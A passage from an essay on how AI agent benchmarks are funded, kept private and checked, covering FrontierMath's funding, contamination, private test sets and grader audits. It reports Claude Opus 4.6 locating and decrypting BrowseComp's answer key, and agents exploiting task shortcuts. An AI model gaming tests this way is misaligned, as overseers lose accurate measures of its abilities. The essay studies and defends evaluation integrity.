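Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in a reply to the post. He wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch from revealing who paid for the work or that OpenAI could see much of the dataset. He also wrote that Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch had told some of the mathematicians that an AI laboratory was paying, but not which one.

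Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later gave a fuller account. Epoch had approached several possible funders before agreeing terms with OpenAI, which commissioned 300 problems and owned them all. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, apart from a planned holdout set of 50. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems and answers to anyone else. It also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, which it requested before the November announcement and received shortly before the o3 announcement in December. The contract had always allowed Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, so Epoch was responsible for not telling them.

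The holdout set was also disputed. In his reply, Besiroglu referred to a set that OpenAI had not seen and that let Epoch check models independently. But Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote that Epoch was still developing it. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes him as saying that he believed OpenAI's score but that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until Epoch had run its own test. Epoch later confirmed that the set was unfinished. OpenAI would also own its 50 problems and receive the questions, but not the solutions.

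So when OpenAI announced the 25% score, it had paid for the benchmark, owned its problems, held the answers and run the test. Epoch had no finished set of unseen problems to check the result against.

Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Several commenters on the LessWrong post wanted this in writing, though one of the mathematicians doubted that anyone could verify even a written promise. Others pointed out that a ban on training would not stop OpenAI from testing small experimental models on the problems to see which designs worked. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, wrote publicly that the company had not used FrontierMath data at all to guide the development of o1 or o3. No one in these exchanges produced evidence that he was wrong, but outsiders had no way to check.

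The holdout set would have helped only up to a point. Suppose a model solves 25% of problems like these. The difference between its scores on the 250 problems OpenAI could see and the 50 whose answers it could not see would have a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{250} + \frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{50}} \approx 0.067,$$

or nearly 7 points. A gap would have to reach about 13 points to be convincing. The holdout could have shown that a score of 25% should have been 2%, but it could not have shown that it should have been 20%. The two sets would also have needed to be equally difficult.

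Some people in the discussion partly defended the arrangement. One thought that informing the public about AI progress probably outweighed the harm of giving OpenAI a useful target. Another roughly estimated that FrontierMath cost between $400,000 and $2 million. Epoch might not have found that much money elsewhere. One critic objected only to the secrecy, not to OpenAI's money or even its access to the solutions.

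That critic was right about the secrecy but underestimated the problem with OpenAI's access. Disclosure would have let the mathematicians decide whether to take part and let readers discount the score, but OpenAI would still have been the only company able to study the answers. If Epoch AI had finished the holdout set before the launch, its own test could at least have ruled out the worst explanations for o3's score. Epoch AI has since promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly. It also accepted another commission from OpenAI to produce harder problems.

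### The case for letting companies do the work

Companies have enough computing power to rerun agents routinely, and they see new models fail, or cheat, months before anyone else. They also know how to get the most out of their own models. GPT-5.4 did far better on CORE-Bench in OpenAI's Codex than in the maintainers' scaffold, and an independent maintainer without OpenAI's help could easily have published the lower score in good faith.

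OpenAI has also published results that did not suit it. In the PaperBench paper's main comparison of models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat OpenAI's o1. OpenAI later released audits that damaged the credibility of software-engineering benchmarks it had recommended. The audits are weaker evidence of good faith, because a company loses little by criticising a benchmark on which it can no longer stand out.

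Outsiders also have their own incentives. Ryan Marten writes in Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks* that people who build benchmarks want the leading laboratories to adopt them and "don't want to point out flaws in their own work". He believes that large portions of popular agent benchmarks contain subtly broken tasks, and that these stay broken until the rest of the benchmark is saturated. Marten is promoting software for updating benchmarks, so he has a reason to stress the problem. But he also helps build benchmarks, and the errors in CORE-Bench support his claim.

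A maintainer can also benefit from a benchmark that looks hard. Tom Adamczewski, an engineer at Epoch AI, said on its podcast that if every other benchmark were saturated, the one team with an unsaturated benchmark would be in an enormously valuable position. A wrong answer key keeps scores low just as a difficult task does. A maintainer whose reputation depends on low scores therefore has a reason not to check too carefully the tasks that every agent fails, even if no AI company has paid it.

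A maintainer independent of AI companies has fewer conflicts of interest, but somebody still has to check its work. A company that publishes its grading code, logs and corrections may deserve more trust than a non-profit that publishes only a ranking.

### Rules for independent evaluators

Written rules on independence are recent, and most of them concern evaluators who assess companies' models rather than maintainers of public benchmarks. In September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations, published an open letter about "embedded" evaluators, who are outsiders working inside AI companies. Under its *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), frontier AI companies should not own or govern these evaluators or do other significant business with them. The evaluators should also refuse any payment that depends on their findings, keep full editorial control,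 and disclose their conflicts of interest and the access they received.

Benchmark maintainers could adopt most of these conditions unchanged. They would need to add one on who owns the tasks, since OpenAI controlled who saw FrontierMath without owning any part of Epoch.

The Forum also has a longer standard, AEF-1, which covers third-party evaluations more generally. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, says its own rules build on AEF-1. The most detailed criticism of the standard is Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026). He objects that its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them, and it lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

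Bak-Coleman illustrates the problem with an invented case. A founder gives his shares in an AI company to his sister and leaves to start an evaluation group funded by their father, who had been asked to invest in the company. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary, with equity to replace the shares he gave up. He also worries that the company won't invite him to evaluate it again if his report is critical.

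The last worry is the hardest to address with a code of conduct for evaluators, because the developer decides whom to invite. A contract guaranteeing evaluators access for several years, whatever they find, would help more than another disclosure form. The rules on jobs and shareholdings are easier to tighten, but the field is small, and excluding everyone who has ever worked for an AI company would rule out many qualified people.

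In an earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the Forum's members are closely connected to the industry and to each other through donors and staff. For example, the chief executive of one member, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics, and a METR board member was a founding advisor to another evaluator, Transluce. These connections do not show that anyone changed a result, but agreement between two evaluators is weaker evidence if the same people advise or fund both.

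Government guidance has focused on how to evaluate. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) drafted voluntary practices for automated benchmark evaluations of language models and invited comments until 31 March 2026. The draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, lists validity, transparency and reproducibility as the aims. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the European Union, published advice for third-party evaluators. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) does not cover building evaluations or testing agents, so it offers little to someone who maintains a benchmark for research agents.

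Other proposals address funding. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* suggests that frontier companies pay into a common fund, because charitable support is unpredictable and too small. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would start the fund. A company could then no longer punish a critical evaluator by ending a contract, but the companies might still weaken the fund together. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* recommends that no evaluator depend on a single funder or give companies seats on its board.

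### Comparing possible maintainers

The existing maintainers and evaluators include companies, universities, non-profits, a consortium and government bodies. Their ties are easier to compare than their motives.

Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers, became an outside evaluator for the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Scale's *First independent model evaluator for the USAISI* explains that developers who test with the company can choose whether to share their results with the institute. This may encourage more developers to take part, but it also lets them keep poor results private. Scale is also partly owned by an AI developer, Meta, which bought 49% of it in 2025.

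According to *METR*, an online profile of the organization, METR takes no payment for its evaluations but receives model access and computing from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It therefore still relies on those developers.

Government bodies have public money, but they too need access to models. CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 to test models before release, according to Signal and Syntax's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing*. The UK's AI Security Institute has built one of the largest safety evaluation teams. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes its mission as informing governments, which may leave little time for updating a public leaderboard.

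| Kind of maintainer or evaluator | Example | Main ties to ranked companies | Main advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | OpenAI | Ranks its own models on MLE-bench and PaperBench | Computing power and early knowledge of failures |
| Vendor | Scale AI | Developers are its customers; Meta owns a large share | Staff and systems for testing at scale |
| University | Princeton University | Built one of the scaffolds tested on its own CORE-Bench | No commercial model to promote |
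| Non-profit | METR | Gets model access and computing from developers | Takes no payment for evaluations |
| Non-profit | Epoch AI | OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and owns the 300 problems it commissioned | May test any model and publish the result |
| Non-profit | ARC Prize | Needs developers' cooperation to test unreleased models | Keeps private test sets for its own puzzles |
| Consortium | MLCommons | Members include companies whose products it ranks | Competitors can check each other's results |
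| Government | UK AI Security Institute | Needs developers' cooperation to test unreleased models | Public funding |
| Government | CAISI | Relies on agreements with developers for early access | Public funding |

NIST, which houses CAISI, has begun maintaining benchmarks. In July 2026 it announced a programme called AITE, which scores models on data that developers never see. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the programme will first test models that handle both images and text, using tasks in quantum science, genomics and public-safety video. Research agents would be harder to test this way, because they need somewhere to run code for hours and the maintainer has to keep the answers out of their reach throughout.

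No organization in the table is both free of ties and rich in computing power, so it makes sense to divide the roles. A ranked company can safely help pay for the benchmark, supply computing power and report errors. It should not hold private answers that its competitors can't see, or have the final say in disputes about its own agent. Holding the answers and settling disputes need the least computing power, so a university or non-profit could do both even if companies paid for most of the runs.

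### The price of independence

Running the agents is the most expensive role to hand to an outsider. A full MLE-bench evaluation, with the default three independent attempts (or seeds) at each competition, would take 5,400 GPU-hours, or 225 days on one GPU. A maintainer that reran one new entry every week would need 280,800 GPU-hours a year, enough to keep 32 GPUs running continuously. At an assumed price of one dollar per GPU-hour, the hardware would cost $5,400 per entry and about $281,000 a year. The maintainer would also have to pay for the language models. The total would be lower if agents finished early.

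FML-bench takes somewhat fewer GPU-hours. Zou and colleagues limited each validation run to 40 minutes on one GPU and each attempt to 100 validation runs. Three attempts at each of 18 tasks therefore take at most 3,600 GPU-hours, though FML-bench uses the A100, a more powerful chip than MLE-bench's A10.

Maintainers can save money by testing less. Srikanth and colleagues used MLE-bench's official short version, with 22 competitions and three seeds, and capped each run at $5, so evaluating an agent costs at most $330. With the $20 cap they used for more expensive models, it costs at most $1,320. But they ran the agents' code without GPUs and reported average percentiles instead of medal rates, so nobody could use their figures to confirm a score on the main leaderboard.

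A spot check under the standard conditions would be more useful for that purpose. Suppose an entrant claims medals in 60% of attempts, and the maintainer reruns 22 randomly chosen competitions once each. This takes 528 GPU-hours, about a tenth of what a full rerun needs, but the result could have a standard error of 10 points. It would expose an invented score but not an exaggeration of five points. The maintainer could make the check more precise by asking for the entrant's result on every competition and comparing results on the same 22. A full rerun with three seeds would reduce the standard error to about 3 points if the attempts were independent.

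New benchmarks have also become expensive to build. The host of Epoch AI's podcast put the cost at millions of dollars, and Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team, suggested judging such budgets as a share of AI companies' revenue. A $2 million benchmark would cost a company with $10 billion in annual revenue 0.02% of that revenue, but it could take up most of a small non-profit's budget.

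Staffing is another constraint. Adamczewski was the main experienced engineer on MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch developed with METR. In it, agents rebuild existing programs without seeing the source code. He said the work would have gone much faster with three engineers. When he was interviewed, before the benchmark's release, models could already solve many of the tasks he had created early in the project.

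These costs push outside maintainers to rely on the companies they rank. Free computing or model credits from those companies may be the only way to keep a leaderboard current, and the companies can withdraw them. A maintainer can limit this dependence by accepting credits from several competing companies on the same published terms and keeping enough of its own money to rerun the leading entries.

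### A checklist for judging a maintainer

Few maintainers will have a good answer to every question below. A known tie to one company matters less if outsiders can check the results. But if a maintainer won't disclose who has seen the private answers, readers have no basis for trusting a high score.

- Who paid for the tasks, and who pays for upkeep? Look for named funders and the amount each gives. Ask whether the benchmark would survive if the largest ranked company withdrew.
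- Who owns the tasks? Check whether the owner can stop the maintainer from sharing them with other companies or outside auditors.
- Who has seen the private answers, and when? The terms should be in writing and should rule out using the answers to choose between experimental models, as well as training on them.
- Has the maintainer kept back tasks that no ranked company has seen? Check that the set existed before the score it is supposed to verify, and that it is large enough to reveal a realistic difference.
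- Does the maintainer, or the employer of anyone who wrote the benchmark, have an agent in the ranking? If so, look for a clear label and a comparison without that agent.
- Who ran the leading agents? A result from the developer alone is weaker than one that an outsider has reproduced.
- Who can delay or block publication? Check whether developers may keep poor results private after seeing them.
- Who settles disputes? Nobody should vote on a case that affects their own employer's rank.
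- How does the maintainer look for errors? It should examine tasks in the same way whichever agent passed or failed them, and publish every correction with its date.
- What happens if a developer withdraws access after a bad result? A written agreement that covers future models is better than an invitation for each release.
- Do the people in charge have shares in a ranked company, recent employment or consulting there, or a job offer pending? Ask the same about close relatives and major donors.
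- Can the maintainer afford next year's runs? A benchmark with money for its launch but none for reruns will soon depend on figures that developers supply themselves.

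## Deciding what to publish and what to withhold

Even an independent maintainer has to decide which parts of the benchmark to publish. Publishing the tasks and grading code lets outsiders find mistakes and reproduce scores. SWE-bench, for example, is a software-engineering benchmark built from bug reports in public Python projects. Its tasks were public, so OpenAI was able to have engineers review 1,699 of them in 2024 and keep 500 as an improved set, SWE-bench Verified.

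Public tasks can end up in training data, and developers can tune their agents against them. Keeping tasks secret limits both problems but also hides the maintainer's errors. Each arrangement below has weaknesses, so a maintainer will usually need to combine several.

### Fully public tasks

SWE-bench Verified also shows the downside of openness. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 had the task, its tests and the original programmer's fix, and up to 15 turns to draw out details that the other model shouldn't have been able to give. All three models reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced both for one task when given only its ID.

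This kind of memory can raise scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the task description did not specify, and in its reasoning, the model correctly recalled which version of the software had introduced that parameter. OpenAI does not estimate how many points such leaks added overall.

A controlled experiment in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) gives some idea of how much leaked tests can raise scores. A small model trained on 15,000 clean examples averaged 42.5% on six math and science tests. Another copy of the model, trained on about 13,700 examples that included the six tests three times over, averaged 53.3%. An accidental leak in a much larger body of training text would probably have less effect.

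Developers often train only on the documents that a quality filter ranks highest, and some filters favor pages with benchmark questions. If a filter keeps the top 5% of documents and a leaked question is among them, the question's share of the training data rises twentyfold. *Gaperon* (2025) found that one widely used filter could have about this effect, while the Gaperon team's own filter did not noticeably favor benchmark questions.

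### Markers, filters and passwords

A maintainer who publishes tasks can add a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, to every file. Developers can then search their training data for the string and remove the files that contain it, and a model that reproduces the string was probably trained on those files. According to *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025), this works only if developers know about the string and act on it. It also fails when someone copies a task into a forum post without the string.

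Developers can also search their training data for the text of the tasks. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which presents a family of open models, looked for any run of eight tokens (words or word fragments) that a training document shared with a question from any of 208 benchmarks. It removed the matches for only the 18 benchmarks whose results it reported. It acknowledges that this method misses paraphrased and translated questions, though *Apertus* (2025) did catch some direct translations through overlapping text, perhaps because numbers and formulas look the same in both languages.

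OpenAI recommends password protection for published tasks. This should stop an ordinary web crawler, but a capable agent can get past it if the password is public. In BrowseComp, a benchmark for web-searching agents, the published answers were encrypted, but the key was in the public code. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking, found the key and wrote a program to decrypt the answers. When its web tool couldn't open the encrypted file, it found another copy elsewhere.

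The leaks had little effect on the final score. Anthropic's system card for the model, a report on its abilities and risks, lists 11 problems that a group of Claude agents solved in unintended ways. With the leaks removed, the agents still solved eight of them, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. The score could fall more on a harder benchmark, because the agents would probably solve fewer of those problems without the leaks. It is safer to give the password only to people who request it and agree not to repost the tasks.

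### Private test sets

The maintainer can publish a development set and keep the test set private. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, recommends a held-out set and regular checks for contamination. Its example is GSM8K, a public set of grade-school math problems. Models did significantly worse on a newly written set of similar problems, and the review gives contamination as the likely reason.

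New problems can be harder than the old ones by accident, as researchers found when they rebuilt ImageNet, so a lower score on new problems may only reflect their difficulty. The maintainer can avoid this ambiguity by randomly dividing a single pool of tasks into public and withheld sets before publishing any of them. If an agent then does much better on the public tasks, they have probably leaked or its developer has tuned it to them.

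With few tasks, as in FrontierMath's planned holdout set, comparing public and private scores can detect only large leaks. If a maintainer publishes 25 of 75 pass-or-fail tasks and keeps 50 private, and an agent passes about half of them, only a gap of at least about 24 percentage points between its two scores would be convincing evidence of a leak.

Private tasks have two other weaknesses. Outsiders can't see the answers, so they can't correct wrong ones. Most commercial models also run on their developer's servers, so the developer receives the text of a private task as soon as an agent built on its model attempts it. A contract can forbid the developer to store or study that text, but the maintainer will have trouble checking whether the developer complies.

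### Fresh and rotating tasks

A model can't have trained on a task written after its training cutoff, but this protection is temporary because later models have later cutoffs. Newer agents on a leaderboard may have trained on a two-year-old task that older agents never saw, which gives the newer ones an advantage. A paper's official publication date can also be misleading, because a draft or the code may already have been online for months.

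Another approach is to rotate hidden subsets. The maintainer builds a large private pool of tasks, tests agents on part of it for a few months, and then switches to another part. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) lists rotation among several ways to keep a benchmark useful for longer. Developers have less time to adapt to each subset, but agents tested in different periods face different tasks. If two equally able agents each have a 50% chance of solving each task and take different sets of 25, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 14 percentage points. The maintainer therefore has to retest the leading agents on each new subset.

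Rotation also uses up tasks, and research tasks take a lot of work to replace, especially when a paper's author has to help write the marking scheme, as with PaperBench.

New tasks do not guarantee that a benchmark can distinguish between the best models. LiveBench, a general language-model benchmark, updates its questions regularly, but the top five models in Akhtar and colleagues' data all scored around 79%, within 1.1 points of each other.

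### Submitting the agent to the maintainer

If developers submit their agents, the maintainer can run them without web access, keep the answers on a separate machine and rerun an agent on new tasks whenever a score looks suspicious. A Kaggle organiser who receives only a list of predictions can't do this.

The maintainer then has to pay for the runs, and some companies will refuse to hand over their scaffolds. The isolation is also incomplete, because an agent that relies on a commercial model has to connect to the model developer's servers. Agent developers will want logs to see why their agents failed, but the logs contain the private tasks. The maintainer can instead report the total score and the general type of each failure, such as a crash or a missed deadline.

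### When the solution is a published paper

Keeping the answers private does little good if they are already in the research literature. PaperBench and AIRS-Bench both draw on published papers, and many winning solutions to MLE-bench's competitions are public too. The maintainer can't withdraw this material. It also can't treat all searching as cheating, because reading earlier work is a normal part of research.

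In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents come across benchmark answers while searching the web. They used six sets of medical questions, many of which exam-preparation sites had copied. Their main test agent, Tongyi Deep Research, found the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in one older set. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions sampled from another set.

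It is less clear how much this raised scores. Wang and colleagues estimate an increase of up to 4 points, with the largest effect on 149 biology and chemistry questions. The agent answered 24.8% of all 149 correctly, compared with 20.8% of the 77 for which its search showed no sign of a leak. With only 77 questions, the second figure has a standard error of nearly 5 points. The agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149 questions, so those answers could have added at most 2 points.

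These figures don't carry over directly to research tasks. PaperBench already gives the agent the paper, and the agent still has to write the code and run the experiments. On ResearchGym, however, finding the paper could reveal the method that the benchmark removed.

Wang and colleagues recommend isolated environments, search logs that auditors can inspect, and private or newly generated tasks. For research tasks, the maintainer could also replace the live web with a fixed library of papers and software manuals that predate the target paper. This would allow some literature research without exposing the solution. A model could still know the solution from training, so the target paper would also have to be newer than every ranked model's training cutoff.

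### The Ladder

Even a private test set leaks a little information through its scores. To reduce the leak, Kaggle limits how often contestants can submit and rounds the scores it shows. In 2015 it rounded to five decimal places, which left enough detail for the voting trick with random guesses to work.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes showing a new score only when it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin. If the displayed best is 70% and the margin is 2 points, a submission that scores 71.5% leaves the display at 70%. A submission that scores 72.6% changes it to 72%, because the Ladder rounds to a multiple of the margin. Contestants therefore can't learn from small changes in the score.

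Blum and Hardt proved a limit on the error of the displayed best score. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the margin is $\eta$, the displayed score can rise only about $1/\eta$ times, however many submissions the contestant makes. This limits how many different sequences of scores the contestant could see, and so how many different submissions those scores could lead to. Adding up the chance of a misleading result over all of them gives, for $k$ submissions and $n$ test examples,

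$$\Pr(\text{error} > \varepsilon + \eta) \le \exp\!\left(-2\varepsilon^2 n + \left(\tfrac{1}{\eta}+2\right)\log\tfrac{4k}{\eta} + 1\right).$$

For this probability to be small, $\varepsilon^2$ must exceed roughly $\log(k/\eta)/(\eta n)$. A smaller margin thus reduces $\eta$ but increases $\varepsilon$, and the best compromise makes them about equal. The total error is then of order

$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

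The paper's introduction has $\log(k)$ instead of $\log(kn)$, but the theorem and its proof support the version above. Blum and Hardt also showed that no method can guarantee an error of smaller order than $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$. The table gives both quantities for 1,000 submissions, ignoring constants.

| Test examples | Ladder's guarantee | Best possible guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
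| 1,000 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| 100,000 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

With 1,000 examples, the guarantee allows an error of 24 percentage points, far too much to rank agents that are a few points apart. With 100,000 examples, it allows 6 points. Including the omitted constants, at 95% confidence, these errors rise to about 36 and 8 points. The size of the test set matters much more than the number of submissions. With 100,000 examples, going from a thousand submissions to a million would raise the guaranteed error, without the constants, only from 5.7 to 6.3 points.

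These are worst-case limits, and the Ladder did much better in experiments. Blum and Hardt simulated the voting trick on a leaderboard with 4,000 hidden labels. Kaggle's usual method showed a large false improvement, while the Ladder's error stayed within what luck alone would produce. Blum and Hardt also used the Ladder to rescore 1,785 submissions to a real Kaggle competition, and the rankings hardly changed.

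The Ladder could work for a single MLE-bench task with thousands of test examples, but a leaderboard based on 75 medal results is too small for it. Blum and Hardt's automatic version requires a new submission to beat the previous best by one standard error of the difference between them. If two versions of an agent get different results on 30 of the 75 tasks, one standard error is about 7 percentage points, so the new version would need roughly six more medals before its score appeared. Many real improvements would stay hidden. For small benchmarks, a strict limit on official runs is simpler and probably works better.

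Developers could also get around the Ladder by entering under several names. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test examples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Maintainers should therefore count submissions from all of a company's teams together. Neither the Ladder nor a limit on runs helps if developers can run the grader themselves, as they can with MLE-bench's, which is public.

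### Do private benchmarks last longer?

Akhtar and colleagues compared 56 public language-model benchmarks with 4 private ones and found no meaningful difference in their saturation index, which measures how tightly the top five scores cluster relative to the noise. They concluded that hiding test data does not appear to prevent saturation.

Four benchmarks are too few to support that conclusion. Akhtar and colleagues rated 29 of the 60 benchmarks as highly saturated. If privacy made no difference, there would still be about a 6% chance that none of the four private benchmarks was among the 29, so even that result would not have been statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold. Comparing the index values themselves could detect a somewhat smaller benefit from privacy, but not a moderate one.

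The study also didn't measure contamination in the private benchmarks. Top scores can bunch together even on a completely secret test, because every leading model has learned to do the tasks. On a public test, contamination can push scores together if every model has seen the answers, or apart if only one has. Two benchmarks can therefore have the same saturation index when only one has leaked. Akhtar and colleagues' advice not to rely on secrecy alone is still sound.

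### A recommended split

For a new benchmark, the safest arrangement is to publish the scoring method and keep most of the test material private until the benchmark is retired.

| Material | Who should see it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, software environment and grading code, without the test answers | Everyone | Outsiders can find bugs and check how scores arise |
| A random quarter of the tasks, with answers | Anyone who requests the password; every file carries a canary string | Developers can debug their agents without using the test set |
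| Test tasks and answers | The maintainer and at least two outside reviewers | Few people can leak them, but someone other than the maintainer can find errors |
| Reserve tasks | The maintainer and the same reviewers; no agent runs them until a score needs checking | No model developer has received them during earlier tests |
| Scores on the test tasks | Everyone, as one total with its margin of error for each official run | Results for individual tasks would reveal more about the answers |
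| Logs from the test tasks | The reviewers, then everyone once the tasks retire | Logs reveal the tasks, but outsiders eventually need them to check old scores |
| Retired test tasks and answers | Everyone | Outsiders can reproduce past results and report mistakes |

The reviewers should not work for a company ranked on the benchmark, and they should sign the same access rules as the maintainer. The maintainer should run the agents itself and give them no live web access for tasks whose solutions are in published papers.

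A reserve is worth keeping only if the benchmark is large enough. With 200 test tasks and 100 in reserve, an agent that passes half of each would have a standard error of 6 points on the difference between its two scores, so a gap of 12 points would be suspicious. With 50 and 25, the gap would have to be twice as large to be suspicious. A maintainer with fewer than a hundred tasks should usually put the reserve tasks into the test set, where they make every score more precise.

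## Checking tasks, graders and agent logs

For each private task, the outside reviewers who see it need to check that an agent can succeed only by using the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure, and that the grader accepts every right result and no wrong one. In MLE-bench's taxi-fare task, for example, the task would be at fault if an agent could find the true fares in its container and succeed without any machine learning. The maintainer would fix that by changing the agent's environment. If the grading script rejected good predictions because the rows were in an unexpected order, the grader would be at fault, and the maintainer would change the grading code.

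### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, call these two properties task validity and outcome validity. Their Agentic Benchmark Checklist has ten items on tasks, twenty on outcomes and thirteen on reporting. Some of the task items check whether the environment resets between runs and whether the agent can reach the answers. The outcome items depend on the kind of grader. If a model grades text, for example, the maintainer needs evidence that its grades agree with human grades.

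Zhu and colleagues studied 17 widely used agent benchmarks to write the checklist and then applied it to ten. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. Some flaws raised scores and others lowered them. KernelBench, in which agents write fast programs for GPUs, overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points because its tests covered too few cases. In OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary computer use, 13 of 46 browser tasks had broken because the websites had changed. This lowered one agent's score on the browser tasks by 28 points.

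Small error rates can also reorder a leaderboard. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that agents could pass 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified's tasks with wrong fixes, and that this made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions incorrect.

MLE-bench was among the ten and met 22 of the 24 items that applied to it. Its instructions don't specify the versions of important tools such as Python, and its paper reports no score for a trivial agent. But the assessment was generous. The assessors gave MLE-bench credit for correct answers on the grounds that Kaggle is a reliable source, although the OpenAI team had made many of the test sets and rewritten the grading code.

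The assessment also gave τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, credit for verified answers because its paper described a manual check. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) later reported faults in 25 of the 50 tasks in τ-bench's airline section. A maintainer who fills in the checklist from a benchmark's documentation will miss faults like these, so the tasks also need test runs.

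### Checks before release

The Terminal-Bench team, which builds a benchmark of command-line work, puts every new or changed task through a series of checks, starting with those that need the fewest resources.

The first step is a static review, in which software scans the task's files for simple mistakes and a language model compares them with a written list of requirements. BenchGuard, the tool presented in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), looks for contradictions between the instructions, the reference solution, the grading script and the environment's settings, such as a grader that requires a file the instructions never mention. In a similar review of 168 benchmarks, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports major problems in 5 of 198 science questions from GPQA Diamond and in 137 of 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a broader set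 of expert questions. A person still has to confirm such findings.

Static review misses faults that appear only when the task runs, such as a program that runs out of memory. It also gets harder as tasks grow. A typical task in Terminal-Bench 3.0 has 20 files and 4,000 lines of code.

The reference solution must then earn full marks. If it doesn't, the environment is broken, the grader is wrong or the task is impossible. A pass shows only that the grader accepts one solution. The grader may still reject other correct solutions, and if the reference solution is wrong, a grader built around it will accept the same mistake. Research tasks need several runs of the reference solution, because training the same model twice can give different results. If the pass mark were set at the best result, the reference solution would fail most of the time.

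Next, an agent that does nothing must earn no marks. Testing this would have exposed a serious fault in τ-bench, where 38% of the airline tasks involve a request that the airline's rules forbid. The grader only checked that the booking database had not changed, so Zhu and colleagues' do-nothing agent passed all of these tasks and outscored an agent based on GPT-4o. On research benchmarks, the maintainer should also submit the starting code unchanged and a prediction that ignores the data, such as the average fare for every taxi ride, because a grader that correctly rejects an empty submission may still give these too much credit.

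After these checks, the Terminal-Bench team runs strong agents with normal instructions, and a language model reads their logs. These runs reveal unclear wording, crashes and correct solutions that the task's author did not expect. An easy task that strong agents always fail may be impossible, and a hard task that they always pass may have a shortcut. Zhu and colleagues found a bug in CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, because agents kept succeeding at one type of attack. Fixing it lowered the agents' success rates by 10%. Normal runs reveal less about tasks that no agent can solve yet, because agents fail every time whether a task is impossible or just very difficult.

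Finally, the team tells an agent to cheat, and the task passes if the agent cannot. This run can find weaknesses that an agent with normal instructions would have no reason to look for. But a failed attempt is weak evidence that the task is secure. Even if each attempt had a 26% chance of succeeding, ten independent attempts would all fail about 5% of the time, because $(1-0.26)^{10}$ is about 0.05. Later agents may also find weaknesses that today's can't, so Ryan Marten of Terminal-Bench recommends releasing a benchmark early and repairing it as users report faults. That suits public tasks better than private ones, which few people can inspect.

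The last two checks use the most computing power. One normal run and one cheating run of each MLE-bench task would take up to 3,600 GPU-hours. A maintainer with less computing power could give both runs a shorter time limit, which would still catch many setup faults but would miss those that appear late in a run.

*Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes similar precautions for AGENT4SCI, in which agents try to improve published machine-learning methods for science. Pilot runs on the original research code exposed shortcuts, which the team then removed. Each task now starts from a human-verified reproduction of the published result. A separate agent calculates the final score on held-out data with the standard grading code, so the score never depends on code the research agent wrote. The team still has no results from human researchers for comparison.

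### How grader errors change a score

A grader can reject right results and accept wrong ones. If an agent gets a share $p$ of its results right, and the grader accepts a share $a$ of the right results and $b$ of the wrong ones, the expected score is

$$\text{score} = pa + (1-p)b.$$

Suppose the grader accepts 80% of correct results and 5% of wrong ones. An agent that is right 90% of the time scores 72.5%, and one that is right 10% of the time scores 12.5%, so the measured gap between them is 60 points instead of 80. Even a perfect agent would score only 80%, so a maintainer could mistake the grader's limit for the limit of current agents.

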